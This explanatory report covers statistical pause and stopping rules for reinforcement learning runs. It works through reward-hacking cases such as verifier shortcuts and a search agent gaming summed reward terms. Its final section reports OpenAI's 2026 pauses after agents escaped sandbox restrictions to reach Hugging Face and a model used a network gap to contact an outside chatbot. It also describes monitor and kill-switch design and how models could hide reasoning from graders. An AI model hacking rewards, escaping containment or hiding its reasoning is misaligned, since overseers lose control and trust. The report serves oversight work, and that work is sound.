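If there is no real decline, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds however often the developer checks.

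The size of the bet matters a lot. ZayxShawn used 0.5, which increases wealth in the long run only if more than 63% of the switched answers are losses. In the example, 61% are. With a bet of 0.2, the final wealth would be about 15, just short of the 20 needed for an alarm, although the ordinary paired test found a significant fall. The betting test is less sensitive because it allows checks at any time. If answers kept switching at the same rates, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 550 questions.

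In ZayxShawn's experiments, some agents used no statistical test and kept any change that raised their score on 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and between 72% and 100% of these were false. Agents using the sequential test accepted almost none. When a large improvement was available, an ordinary paired test of fixed size did as well as the sequential test. These experiments changed the prompts of small models, not their weights, so they are evidence about decision rules rather than reinforcement learning.

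The 5% guarantee covers one pair of checkpoints, not a whole run. For 20 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would raise the required wealth from 20 to 400, and reaching that would take about twice as many questions.

Finding no significant decline doesn't show that the model is unchanged. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a sequential test that has three possible conclusions: accuracy improved, worsened, or changed by no more than a set tolerance. The test is for tasks where people have to grade the answers. A judge model helps choose which questions to grade, and questions where both versions of the model give the same final answer need no grading. The method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two datasets.

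### Counting consecutive declines

Many teams would prefer a simpler rule, such as stopping after several falls in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In the paper's main test, the rule caught 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones.

These results come entirely from artificial score curves, generated without training or replaying any real model. The curves simulate reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a learned reward model. In the hacking runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the healthy runs, the underlying score rose until the end. None of the simulated reinforcement learning curves leveled off, although real runs can.

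The chance of a false alarm on a plateau is easy to calculate. If the true score is constant and the noise is independent, every ordering of k + 1 scores is equally likely, and only one ordering is a straight decline. The probability of k straight declines in a given window is therefore 1/(k + 1)!, or 1/24 for three. A run contains many overlapping windows, so the chance of an alarm somewhere is much higher:

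| Straight declines required | In a given window | Somewhere in 6 scores | Somewhere in 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 52% | 97% |
| 3 | 1/24 | 11% | 47% |
| 4 | 1/120 | 1.5% | 11% |

The simulated runs had about six evaluations each. On a flat run of that length, the two-decline rule would raise a false alarm about half the time, compared with the reported 1.5% on runs that kept rising. (The calculation assumes no ties, which would interrupt a decline.)

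Requiring more declines makes the rule slower. In the simulation, a rule of four declines stopped at most two of 200 jobs, because most runs ended before they had four bad scores. Testing more often saved more computing time. Tests every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, compared with 9.9% for tests every 15% and 0.7% for tests every 30%. But frequent tests also give noise more chances to cause a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule wrongly stopped 14% of healthy runs and missed 30% of hacking ones.

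The rule also doesn't account for the size of a fall. Two falls of 0.1 points trigger it, but a fall of 10 points followed by a tiny recovery does not. It works better as a reason to run a paired test than as a reason to stop.

Patience rules count evaluations without a new best score. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) includes one that stops training after two rounds without improvement on a held-out test. If a model's underlying performance is flat and it has been scored six times, there is a 75% chance that neither of the next two scores will beat the best so far. Such a rule can save computing time when a model has stopped improving, but triggering it is almost no evidence that the model has got worse.

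### Coarse tests and slow starts

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs with proofs that software could check. Their held-out sets had only 58 to 129 tasks, so solving one or two more or fewer tasks moved the score by a point or more.

In one experiment, a 35-billion-parameter model also had to fix real software bugs. Ma and colleagues tested it on 109 bugs every five steps and put the standard error of each score at about 4 points. They therefore judged the runs by their trends. These are the percentages of bugs fixed in two runs, one with help from a second model that specialized in proofs:

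| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the specialist | 59.6 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Without it | 62.4 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

With the specialist, the score rose by 0.29 points per step, and a trend that strong would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0008). No single change from one test to the next was large enough to show this. Without the specialist, the trend was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67).

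However, a flat trend can hide a rise followed by a fall. The run without the specialist dropped from 68.8% to 63.3% at step 30, a net loss of six bugs. The paired z value is 2.4 if the model lost six bugs and gained none, but only 1.2 if it lost 16 and gained 10. The published totals fit both cases, so they can't show whether the decline was real.

A low score early in a run is also hard to interpret. On a task that required repairing proofs about real software, the 35-billion-parameter model started at 3.1% and reached 68.8%, while a 14-billion-parameter model never got above 3.4% and was at 0% after 120 steps. With 58 test tasks, both models began with about two successes or fewer, so no one could have told from the early scores which would improve. A rule that demanded clear progress on the held-out test from the start could have ended the larger model's run too soon, though waiting didn't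 help the smaller one.

The training reward provided more information in the successful run because it gave partial credit for unfinished proofs. A rising reward is a reasonable argument for waiting when the held-out score is still near zero and has almost no room to fall, but a bad one once that score is falling. In earlier runs on another task, Ma and colleagues trained a second network to predict rewards, and the training reward improved while the held-out success rate fell.

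### False alarms and late detection

A stricter threshold prevents false alarms but misses more real declines. Suppose a developer tests 500 questions at each check, with 115 switched answers as in the example, and wants to detect a real 5-point fall. Three possible rules compare as follows, assuming independent checks:

| Rule | False alarm somewhere in 20 checks of a flat run | Chance of catching the fall at one check |
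|---|---|---|
| Paired test at 5% | 64% | 75% |
| Paired test at 0.25% | 5% | 32% |
| Alarm at z above 1, then a test at 1% on 1,500 fresh questions | 3% | 87% |

The two-stage rule does better because it gives each suspicious checkpoint a much larger test. A flat run would trigger about three of the larger tests in 20 checks. The strict single test has a 32% chance of catching the fall at each check, so it would take about three checks on average to raise an alarm.

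The second test should use fresh questions because repeating the same test can repeat the same mistake. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) makes this point about gates for updates to an agent's memory. The chance that both tests are wrong is the product of their error rates if their errors are independent, but a second test that always makes the same errors as the first adds no information.

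Averaging the scores of neighboring checkpoints also reduces noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this improved decisions about which models would do best at the end of training, by an average of 2.4% across 30 tasks. But an average of the last three scores is slower to show a sudden fall, and any lag between the metric and the model's real ability adds to the delay.

How long to wait depends on how much computing time another check takes. In Ma and colleagues' largest runs, a step took about an hour on 32 GPUs, so waiting five more steps for another held-out test used about 160 GPU-hours, compared with at least 3,500 for a whole run. If an earlier checkpoint is saved, late detection mainly wastes the computing time since the decline began, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm before abandoning a run of that size.

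## Setting the pause rule and acting on it

A statistical test can show that a decline is real, but it doesn't determine who halts the run, which checkpoint to return to or what must change before training resumes. A team should settle these questions before training starts.

### The written gate

The table shows a gate for the invented run from the earlier examples, which is due to last 1,000 steps.

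| Entry | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Main metric | Accuracy on 500 held-out questions, with fixed prompts, decoding settings and parser |
| Supporting metrics | Training reward minus trusted re-score on 500 rollouts; share of valid outputs |
| Baseline | Step 400, the latest checkpoint to pass a retest on fresh questions |
| Schedule | Re-score every 25 steps, held-out test every 50 |
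| Alarm | Accuracy down with a paired z above 1, gap up by 5 points, or valid outputs down by 3 points |
| Confirmation | A fall in accuracy that is significant at 1% on 1,500 fresh questions |
| Automatic actions | On an alarm, save a checkpoint and start the larger test; on confirmation, halt updates |
| Decision | A named person outside the training team approves any restart |
| Restart | A known cause, a repair, and a short run that passes the same gate |

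The main metric should test the task the model is training for, because a general benchmark can miss damage from reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against it. When the judge favored answers that praised themselves, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model to compare answers, the biased run scored higher than the clean one, 10.5 to 8.5.

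How often to test depends on how long a test takes. For Verma's search agent, a full validation pass took about 68 minutes and a training step about 50 seconds. Testing every 50 steps would have taken longer than the training itself, while testing every 500 would have added about 16% to the training time. Verma recommends testing such agents every 500 to 1,000 steps. That interval is too long to rely on alone, because hacking in Wang and colleagues' runs began between steps 68 and 478 and usually spread quickly over the next 100 steps. Re-scoring the training rollouts is a good way to check between tests, because the training software has already generated them.

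The choice of threshold matters most when a fault grows slowly. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both exceeded their thresholds: the gap between the biased and the clean reward, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, the start ranged from step 91 to 95 in one run, but from step 301 to 443 in another. Verma advises using one's own stable runs to set limits for measures such as KL, since no universal value exists.

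The gate also affects which checkpoints to keep. Verma suggests keeping only two, because full disks had crashed runs. If the software saves every 25 steps, both may date from after a decline began. The software should therefore never delete the baseline, and should keep every later checkpoint until there is a new baseline.

A sensible rule automates the pause but leaves the restart to a person, because an unnecessary pause loses some time, while a mistaken restart can reinforce the fault. That person's deadlines shouldn't depend on the run. If the team allows overrides, each should require a written reason and an expiry date, or people will probably bypass the rule the first time it is inconvenient. The automatic pause can also fail, so it is worth triggering it on purpose before the run starts.

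### Hard limits, agreement and two stages

The easiest rule to write is a single hard limit, such as pausing whenever accuracy falls by 2 points. An agreement rule pauses the run only when several signals worsen together. A two-stage rule starts with a sensitive check that uses little compute. An alarm from that check triggers a larger test, and only the larger test can pause the run.

The table compares them on 500-question tests in which 115 answers switch between checkpoints, as in the earlier example. It assumes that the checks are independent. For the agreement rule, it also assumes that each of three signals has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting a real fall.

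| Rule | False pause somewhere in 20 checks of a flat run | Chance of catching a 5-point fall at one check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy down by more than 2 points | 98% | 92% |
| Accuracy down by 5 points or more | 22% | 54% |
| Two of three signals agree | 14% | 84%, or 58% if one signal doesn't respond to the fault |
| Alarm, then a test on 1,500 fresh questions | 3% | 87% |

The agreement rule looks better here than it would in practice. Signals that come from the same rollouts tend to go wrong together, and many faults don't affect all of them. Verma's automatic monitor, for example, stops a run for collapse only if entropy is low, rewards within groups have stopped varying and held-out accuracy isn't improving. Low entropy alone produces a warning, because a model can become more confident in its answers as it improves. This is sensible protection against collapse, but a policy that is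 learning to exploit the reward can keep its rewards varied for hundreds of steps and never meet the second condition. Verma handles that case with a separate rule to stop the run and audit the reward whenever it rises while held-out accuracy falls.

Some failures need no statistics. Verma's monitor halts at once if the loss becomes undefined or the probability ratios in the update explode.

The main drawback of the two-stage rule is that it needs many fresh questions. Over 20 checks of a flat run, the three or so larger tests use about 4,500 questions. The supporting alarms in the written gate will trigger more of these tests and so use more questions. Even if they doubled the number of larger tests, though, the chance of a false pause in 20 checks would rise only from about 3% to 6%.

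### Applying the rule

At step 600 of the invented run, the log shows these changes since the baseline:

| Measure | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward (share of rollouts the verifier accepts) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Share the trusted re-score accepts | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Held-out accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Valid outputs | 98% | 93% |

All three alarms go off. The paired z for accuracy is 2.3, the gap between reward and re-score has grown from 1 point to 16, and the valid share has fallen by 5 points. The software saves a checkpoint and gives both models 1,500 new questions. The later model misses 205 questions that the earlier one answered correctly, and correctly answers 139 that the earlier one missed. Its accuracy is therefore 4.4 points lower, with a z of 3.6. That is well above the 2.33 needed for a 1% test, so updates halt.

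The re-score is the most informative measure here. With 500 rollouts from different tasks, the margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 3 to 4 points. Reward has risen by 22 points, but only 7 of those points remain after re-scoring, so about two-thirds of the apparent progress is false. The remaining third seems to be real progress on the training tasks, but it did not carry over to new questions. Formatting accounts for perhaps half of the fall in accuracy. Seven percent of outputs are now invalid, above the limit of roughly 5% in Verma's promotion gates.

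If the gap had widened but the larger test had found no fall in accuracy, the team could let the run continue while someone read the rollouts. It should still not scale up, because an exploit that does no harm in 1,000 steps may come to dominate the model's behavior in 10,000.

### Diagnosis and restart

The order of the checks matters, because a faulty test would make all the later work pointless.

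1. Rerun the evaluation on both checkpoints with the same script. If the baseline no longer scores about 60%, the test has changed. Verma describes another telltale sign: if outputs are badly formatted in the evaluation but fine in training, the two programs are probably using different chat templates. In the invented run, the baseline scores 60% again and the training rollouts show the same fall in valid outputs, so the decline is real.

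2. Read about 50 rewarded rollouts from each checkpoint, on the same tasks and in random order. If 10% of them share a fault, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. Here, many of the later rollouts end with a list of possible answers and never mark a final one.

3. Split the reward into parts. For a reward with several components, this means plotting each one separately. The invented run has only one, so the team sorts accepted rollouts by where the verifier found the answer. Answers in the marked place have gone from 51% of all rollouts to 57%, and answers found elsewhere from 1% to 17%. Nearly three-quarters of the rise therefore comes from the verifier's willingness to search the whole text.

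4. Re-score saved rollouts from the checkpoints in between. This shows when the gap opened, and whether real success on the training tasks was still rising at the end.

5. Find the last good checkpoint by bisection: test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Eight checkpoints need only three tests. The re-score gap is a better guide than accuracy, because it changes more and usually starts earlier. Suppose it opened between steps 450 and 475. The team returns to step 450, even if accuracy looked fine at step 500, because by then the policy was already practicing the exploit.

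6. Repair the cause. The verifier now accepts an answer only in the marked place and rejects lists. Before using it, the team runs it on the labeled audit set, since a stricter verifier may reject more right answers.

7. Test the repair on a short run from step 450. The original fault took 150 steps to trigger the rule, so a 50-step trial would prove very little. It is better to run at least 150 steps and to change one thing at a time.

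8. Resume if the short run passes the whole gate on questions the team has not used before. Passing means more than the disappearance of the old symptom. In a chain of six coding runs, Verma's repairs mostly worked, but they kept exposing new faults, from collapsing entropy to growing answers to a badly chosen learning rate.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find when hacking began. The agent saw the prompts, answers, scores and grading criteria from the training log, but not the clean reward. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how often it appeared and then narrowed down when it started. Over six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A self-praising or oddly phrased answer can look normal until someone compares it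 with earlier ones, so it makes sense to read both checkpoints side by side. Each run had only one planted bias, so a real log would probably be harder to interpret.

Returning to a checkpoint means restoring the training state as well as the weights. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that also restores the optimizer's state (its running record of past updates), the learning-rate schedule and the step counter. It doesn't restore the settings that control which extra rewards are active, because the purpose of going back is to train with different settings. A repaired verifier should likewise stay in place after a rollback.

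Sometimes the last good model predates reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* compares repairs for a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat from its fine-tuning examples. A fixed penalty for each detected hack let the true score recover and keep improving. Telling the model to use the loophole during training, then dropping that instruction for the test, nearly eliminated cheating in the test but held back the true score early on. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout the run. All these repairs need a way to recognize hacks, so the quality of the re-score limits what a team can fix.

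### The search agent with a healthy reward

Verma's search agent went wrong in training while the dashboard looked fine, and the first repair was mistaken. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search tool. Its reward was the sum of five parts: word overlap with the right answer (F1), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Because the parts were summed, the agent could improve its score by behaving well even when its answers were wrong.

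At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy (the share of answers identical to a stored one) averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 19.9%, although the reward looked healthy at 0.50. About 88% of answers appeared to be grounded in the retrieved text, and the agent was making only about one search per question. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with answers growing until they hit the length limit. Verma thought the limit was the problem and doubled it, but the run collapsed again by step 1,416.

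The two-stage rule would have triggered an alarm at step 1,000. Verma doesn't give the size of the first test, so we can't tell whether it alone could have shown that the fall was real. If the averages came from the small tests Verma used at first, with about 36 questions on each of six datasets, the z value for the fall would be only about 1.7. With 500 questions per dataset, it would be above 6. A confirmation test on 1,500 questions would almost certainly have detected a fall this large, and a pause then would have come 302 steps before the collapse. That is only about four hours of training at 50 seconds a step, and the wrong diagnosis may well have wasted more time.

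Splitting the reward would have been the most useful check, because it would have shown whether the agent was earning its points for correct answers or for behavior. Verma's eventual repair made the behavior terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behavior

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and behavior is the grounding bonus minus the penalties. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0.73 for a perfect answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0 for a completely wrong answer, which therefore gets no grounding bonus.

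Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and comparison runs support the design. A version without the multiplier didn't collapse but did worse, and one that rewarded F1 alone collapsed by about step 600 after making excessive searches. It is less clear how much accuracy the repair added, because Verma's two large evaluations of the best agent gave conflicting results.

The formula also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so training doesn't discourage an agent from making a dozen pointless searches when it is likely to fail. A short run should check for this side effect. Verma warns that on tasks where nearly every answer scores zero, the multiplier switches off the behavior terms almost completely.

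### The Dafny run and its shared verifier

A held-out test can fail to protect a run if it uses the same verifier as the reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program earned 1 point if it passed verification and 0.1 if it only compiled. Tan trained the model on 618 tasks and held out 265 for validation.

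| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not measured) | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The evidence for a decline after step 430 is weak, although this looks like a clear case for returning to that step and Tan describes the later divergence as a sign of overfitting. With 265 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and step 430 had the highest of roughly 100 validation scores, so luck probably raised it. A fall of 4.2 points from such a peak is about what noise could produce. The widening gap between training and validation is much better evidence that the extra reward did not carry over.

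The more serious fault affected both columns. Tan read the answers to five validation tasks at each checkpoint and found that many were very short. One task, a packing problem, required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier correctly accepted these programs as meeting their specifications, but the specifications did not describe the intended tasks. The model at step 430 exploited the tasks in the same way, so going back to it would not have fixed the problem. A statistical gate on this validation score would have missed the problem too, because the score counted these programs as correct.

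Tan fixed the tasks rather than the verifier. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task in a wider benchmark on its difficulty, how closely the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on the filtered set, validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150.

This second decline is too large to be noise on 230 test tasks (z is about 4). Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the pattern fits unstable training better than hacking or overfitting. Tan treats the low scores as a sign that the filtered tasks are a stricter test, which is plausible but doesn't explain why both scores fell. A later version that let the model see the verifier's error messages and try again raised the pass rate on the filtered benchmark from 9.7% to 31.1%. The repair was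 worthwhile, but the first short run after it needed its own check before training continued.

### Stopping because gains have flattened

A team may also want to end a run that is no longer improving. This is a decision about cost, so it doesn't need the urgency of a pause or the same diagnosis. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose stopping when recent progress is a small share of total progress:

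(r_t − r_(t−k)) / (r_t − r_1) ≤ δ

Here r_t is the average reward now, r_(t−k) the average k steps ago and r_1 the average at the start. The developer chooses the window k and the limit δ. Four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made about 70% to 80% of their gain in reward before a plateau that began around a fifth of the way through training. According to the paper, training beyond 70% to 80% of one pass through the data brings negligible gains.

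That conclusion is about training reward on one set of math problems, so it shouldn't be treated as a general limit. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times and kept improving. The formula is also unreliable when training starts slowly, because the numerator and denominator are both close to zero and noise determines the result. A team could avoid this by requiring a minimum total gain before the rule applies.

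The rule does not protect against falling quality. Suppose the invented run's reward began at 0.44, reached 0.72 fifty steps before the alarm, and stood at 0.74 at the alarm. The last fifty steps then account for 0.02/0.30, or about 7%, of the total gain, so a 5% limit would let the run continue as accuracy fell. If the reward later leveled off at 0.74, the rule would end the run and keep a model that had learned to list answers.

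*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* uses a better signal. In the final phase, its method stops training when the best development-set score has improved by less than a fixed amount over several evaluations, then restores the best checkpoint. *Critical-State RL* (2026) shows roughly how much the choice of signal matters, using a toy formula in which the true score peaks at 0.565 and then declines while the proxy keeps rising. Stopping on the true score ended training after 9.2 steps on average, with a true score of 0.560. Stopping on the proxy ended it after 19.0 steps, with a true score of 0.547, and continuing to step 60 reduced the true score to 0.449. In this example, stopping at all mattered more than stopping on the right metric, but only because the proxy flattened soon after the true score peaked, which has not happened in the invented run.

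A flat reward can also mean different things. Verma suggests checking the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical. If few groups are like this, the model may still be learning, and waiting is reasonable. If most are, and held-out accuracy is also flat, more steps on the same tasks won't help, and the team should change the tasks or the reward.

### Do pauses waste compute and kill good runs?

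Scores fluctuate and models can improve after a long delay, so Verma warns that a team may stop a run that was about to improve. Pausing can also waste computing time. In Ma and colleagues' largest runs, which used 32 GPUs, a one-day pause would waste 768 GPU-hours if nothing else used the machines, about a fifth of a run of 3,500 GPU-hours.

This is a strong argument against sensitive one-stage rules and a weaker one against the two-stage rule. With a 3% chance of a false pause, the expected loss on a healthy run is about 23 GPU-hours. A run that starts to decline halfway and continues to the end wastes about 1,750 GPU-hours, roughly 980 more than a one-day pause. Ignoring the compute used by the tests, the two-stage rule therefore saves GPU time overall if more than about one run in 40 really declines. Releasing the GPUs to other jobs during the diagnosis would reduce the loss from each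 pause.

Compute saved is a poor way to judge a stopping rule, however. In simulations for *EvalStop*, Zhang and colleagues compared their rule, which stops a run after two straight declines, with simpler ones. Stopping every run halfway through wasted the least compute (14.9%, compared with 26.9% for their rule), but it also ended 64.5% of the healthy runs early. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones. These percentages won't transfer to real training, but the ranking shows that a rule can waste the least compute and still end most healthy runs early.

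If the team thinks a paused run might recover, it can let a copy continue for a fixed number of steps during the diagnosis, then test the copy on fresh questions. This is most reasonable when the re-score gap is stable and the cause is unclear. It is much less promising in the invented run, because every further step rewards the exploit.

### Keeping gate metrics out of the reward

The other objection is that a metric stops being independent once it influences training. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target. The objection is clearly right about metrics that enter the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that some setups produced degenerate outputs when a monitor influenced training, and counts these as hacking the monitor.

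Using a metric to accept or reject a finished checkpoint puts much less pressure on the metric than training against it. An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, illustrates this with a search for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a phrase will probably find one, but a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a given phrase in French will attract a passerby who uses ChatGPT instead of knowing the language. The post is about tests for misalignment, but the same reasoning applies to a quality gate. Twenty checks in a run produce 20 yes-or-no decisions, whereas R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million graded rollouts.

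The pressure from each attempt is small, but it accumulates. If a team tries five useless repairs and each has a 10% chance of passing the restart test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. The post includes the caveat that selection adds little when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are sound and sound models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being sound. The team should therefore record every attempted repair and make the restart test stricter after each failure.

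Repairs also make the trusted re-score less independent of the verifier. If the team rewrites the verifier until it agrees with the re-scorer, the two will share blind spots, and the gap between their scores will close whether or not the model improves. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues similarly argue that models and evaluators adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. After such a repair, the next re-score should come from a different model or from people.

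Some useful metrics can still go in the reward. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about detectors, argues that some measures do more good in training and others when held back for evaluation, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. Format validity is a good candidate for the reward because programs can check it easily and other tests can catch a model that produces well-formatted nonsense. Accuracy on fresh questions is more useful when held back.

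A team needs separate sets of questions for alarms, confirmation and the final test. It can reuse the alarm set throughout the run, since a failure there only triggers another test. It should use each confirmation set only once. It should not use the final test set until training is over, because even a careful team will have chosen its checkpoints and repairs partly from results on the other sets.

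## What AI developers do and disclose

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice in the second half of 2026 and then withheld a finished model. It paused in response to security breaches and misbehavior by AI agents, and did not attribute either pause to a fall in held-out accuracy. The case of the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is closer to a quality problem, because the model had become better at finishing hard tasks but worse at telling users what it had done.

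### The August pause

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first stopped frontier models from generating output in its research clusters, but only in runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

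OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a broader slowdown. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behavior. This decision not to scale up had no fixed end date because it depended on what the smaller runs showed.

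The two triggers were the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if the company never plans to release it. A high test score can therefore be a reason to pause for security, whereas a low score triggers a quality gate.

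The August page also sets out a pause rule with time limits:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
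4. If a violation of a critical security boundary looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. The two-stage quality gate instead halts updates only after a larger test has confirmed the decline. Both make sense because the consequences of waiting differ. Waiting for a second accuracy test wastes some computing time, but waiting while an agent attacks someone else's systems could allow harm that restoring a checkpoint can't undo.

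OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, though the share varies widely between workloads. In August the monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has since extended it to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

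### The failed halt in September

On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

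Detection was well within the August target, but the halt took about five times as long as the 30 minutes allowed for a decision. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". People who expect an automatic halt may assume that a run is allowed to continue because it hasn't stopped. A pause rule should therefore require someone to check that the run has stopped.

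OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The pause became permanent for the model that had reached the chatbot, and OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment work. TechSpot doesn't report why OpenAI chose this over returning to an earlier checkpoint. One plausible reason is that nobody could tell how early the model had picked up the tendency. A team can date a widening re-score gap by regrading saved rollouts, but a behavior that appears only when the model finds an opportunity may not show up in earlier rollouts.

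### Control Room

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an ID when it starts and sends that ID with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if a monitor or a person has ended the job.

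Control Room's halt doesn't depend on the training code, which differs from job to job and changes often. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running after Control Room cuts it off, but it can't get any more output from the model. In a GRPO run, that would end learning once the last batch is used up, because every update needs new rollouts. The halt would not save a checkpoint, so a team that wants to resume the run has to arrange for one separately.

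OpenAI says output stops within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and the company is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. This design would make little sense for a quality gate. Verma's search agent took about 50 seconds per training step, so a decline in its accuracy would barely grow in 35 seconds. An hour without trusted re-scores would also rarely justify stopping a healthy run.

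The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a model gives the order. Even with Control Room in place in September, the run could have continued for two and a half hours if everyone had waited for someone else to act. The Insider reports that the monitoring model on each frontier run can now give the order itself, which addresses this source of delay.

Before relying on its new monitors, OpenAI tested them on recorded activity from the July breach. Business Today reports that in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after studying that breach, so the test resembles checking a verifier on the cases its developers used to tune it. The September alert is better evidence because the monitors caught something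 new. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without the number of stops that followed false alerts, outsiders can't estimate how much good training the system interrupts.

### The September guidelines

On September 28, while the second pause was still in effect, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a run may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would apply to runs already under way as well as new ones. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

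The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical recommendations, including that both AI agents and people review the training datasets and that developers tune graders to penalize models that exploit a test environment. Several of the recommendations would also help with quality.

Developers should also track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and set blocking thresholds for that rate. The guidelines advise against letting automated graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalized suspicious thoughts, the model could learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

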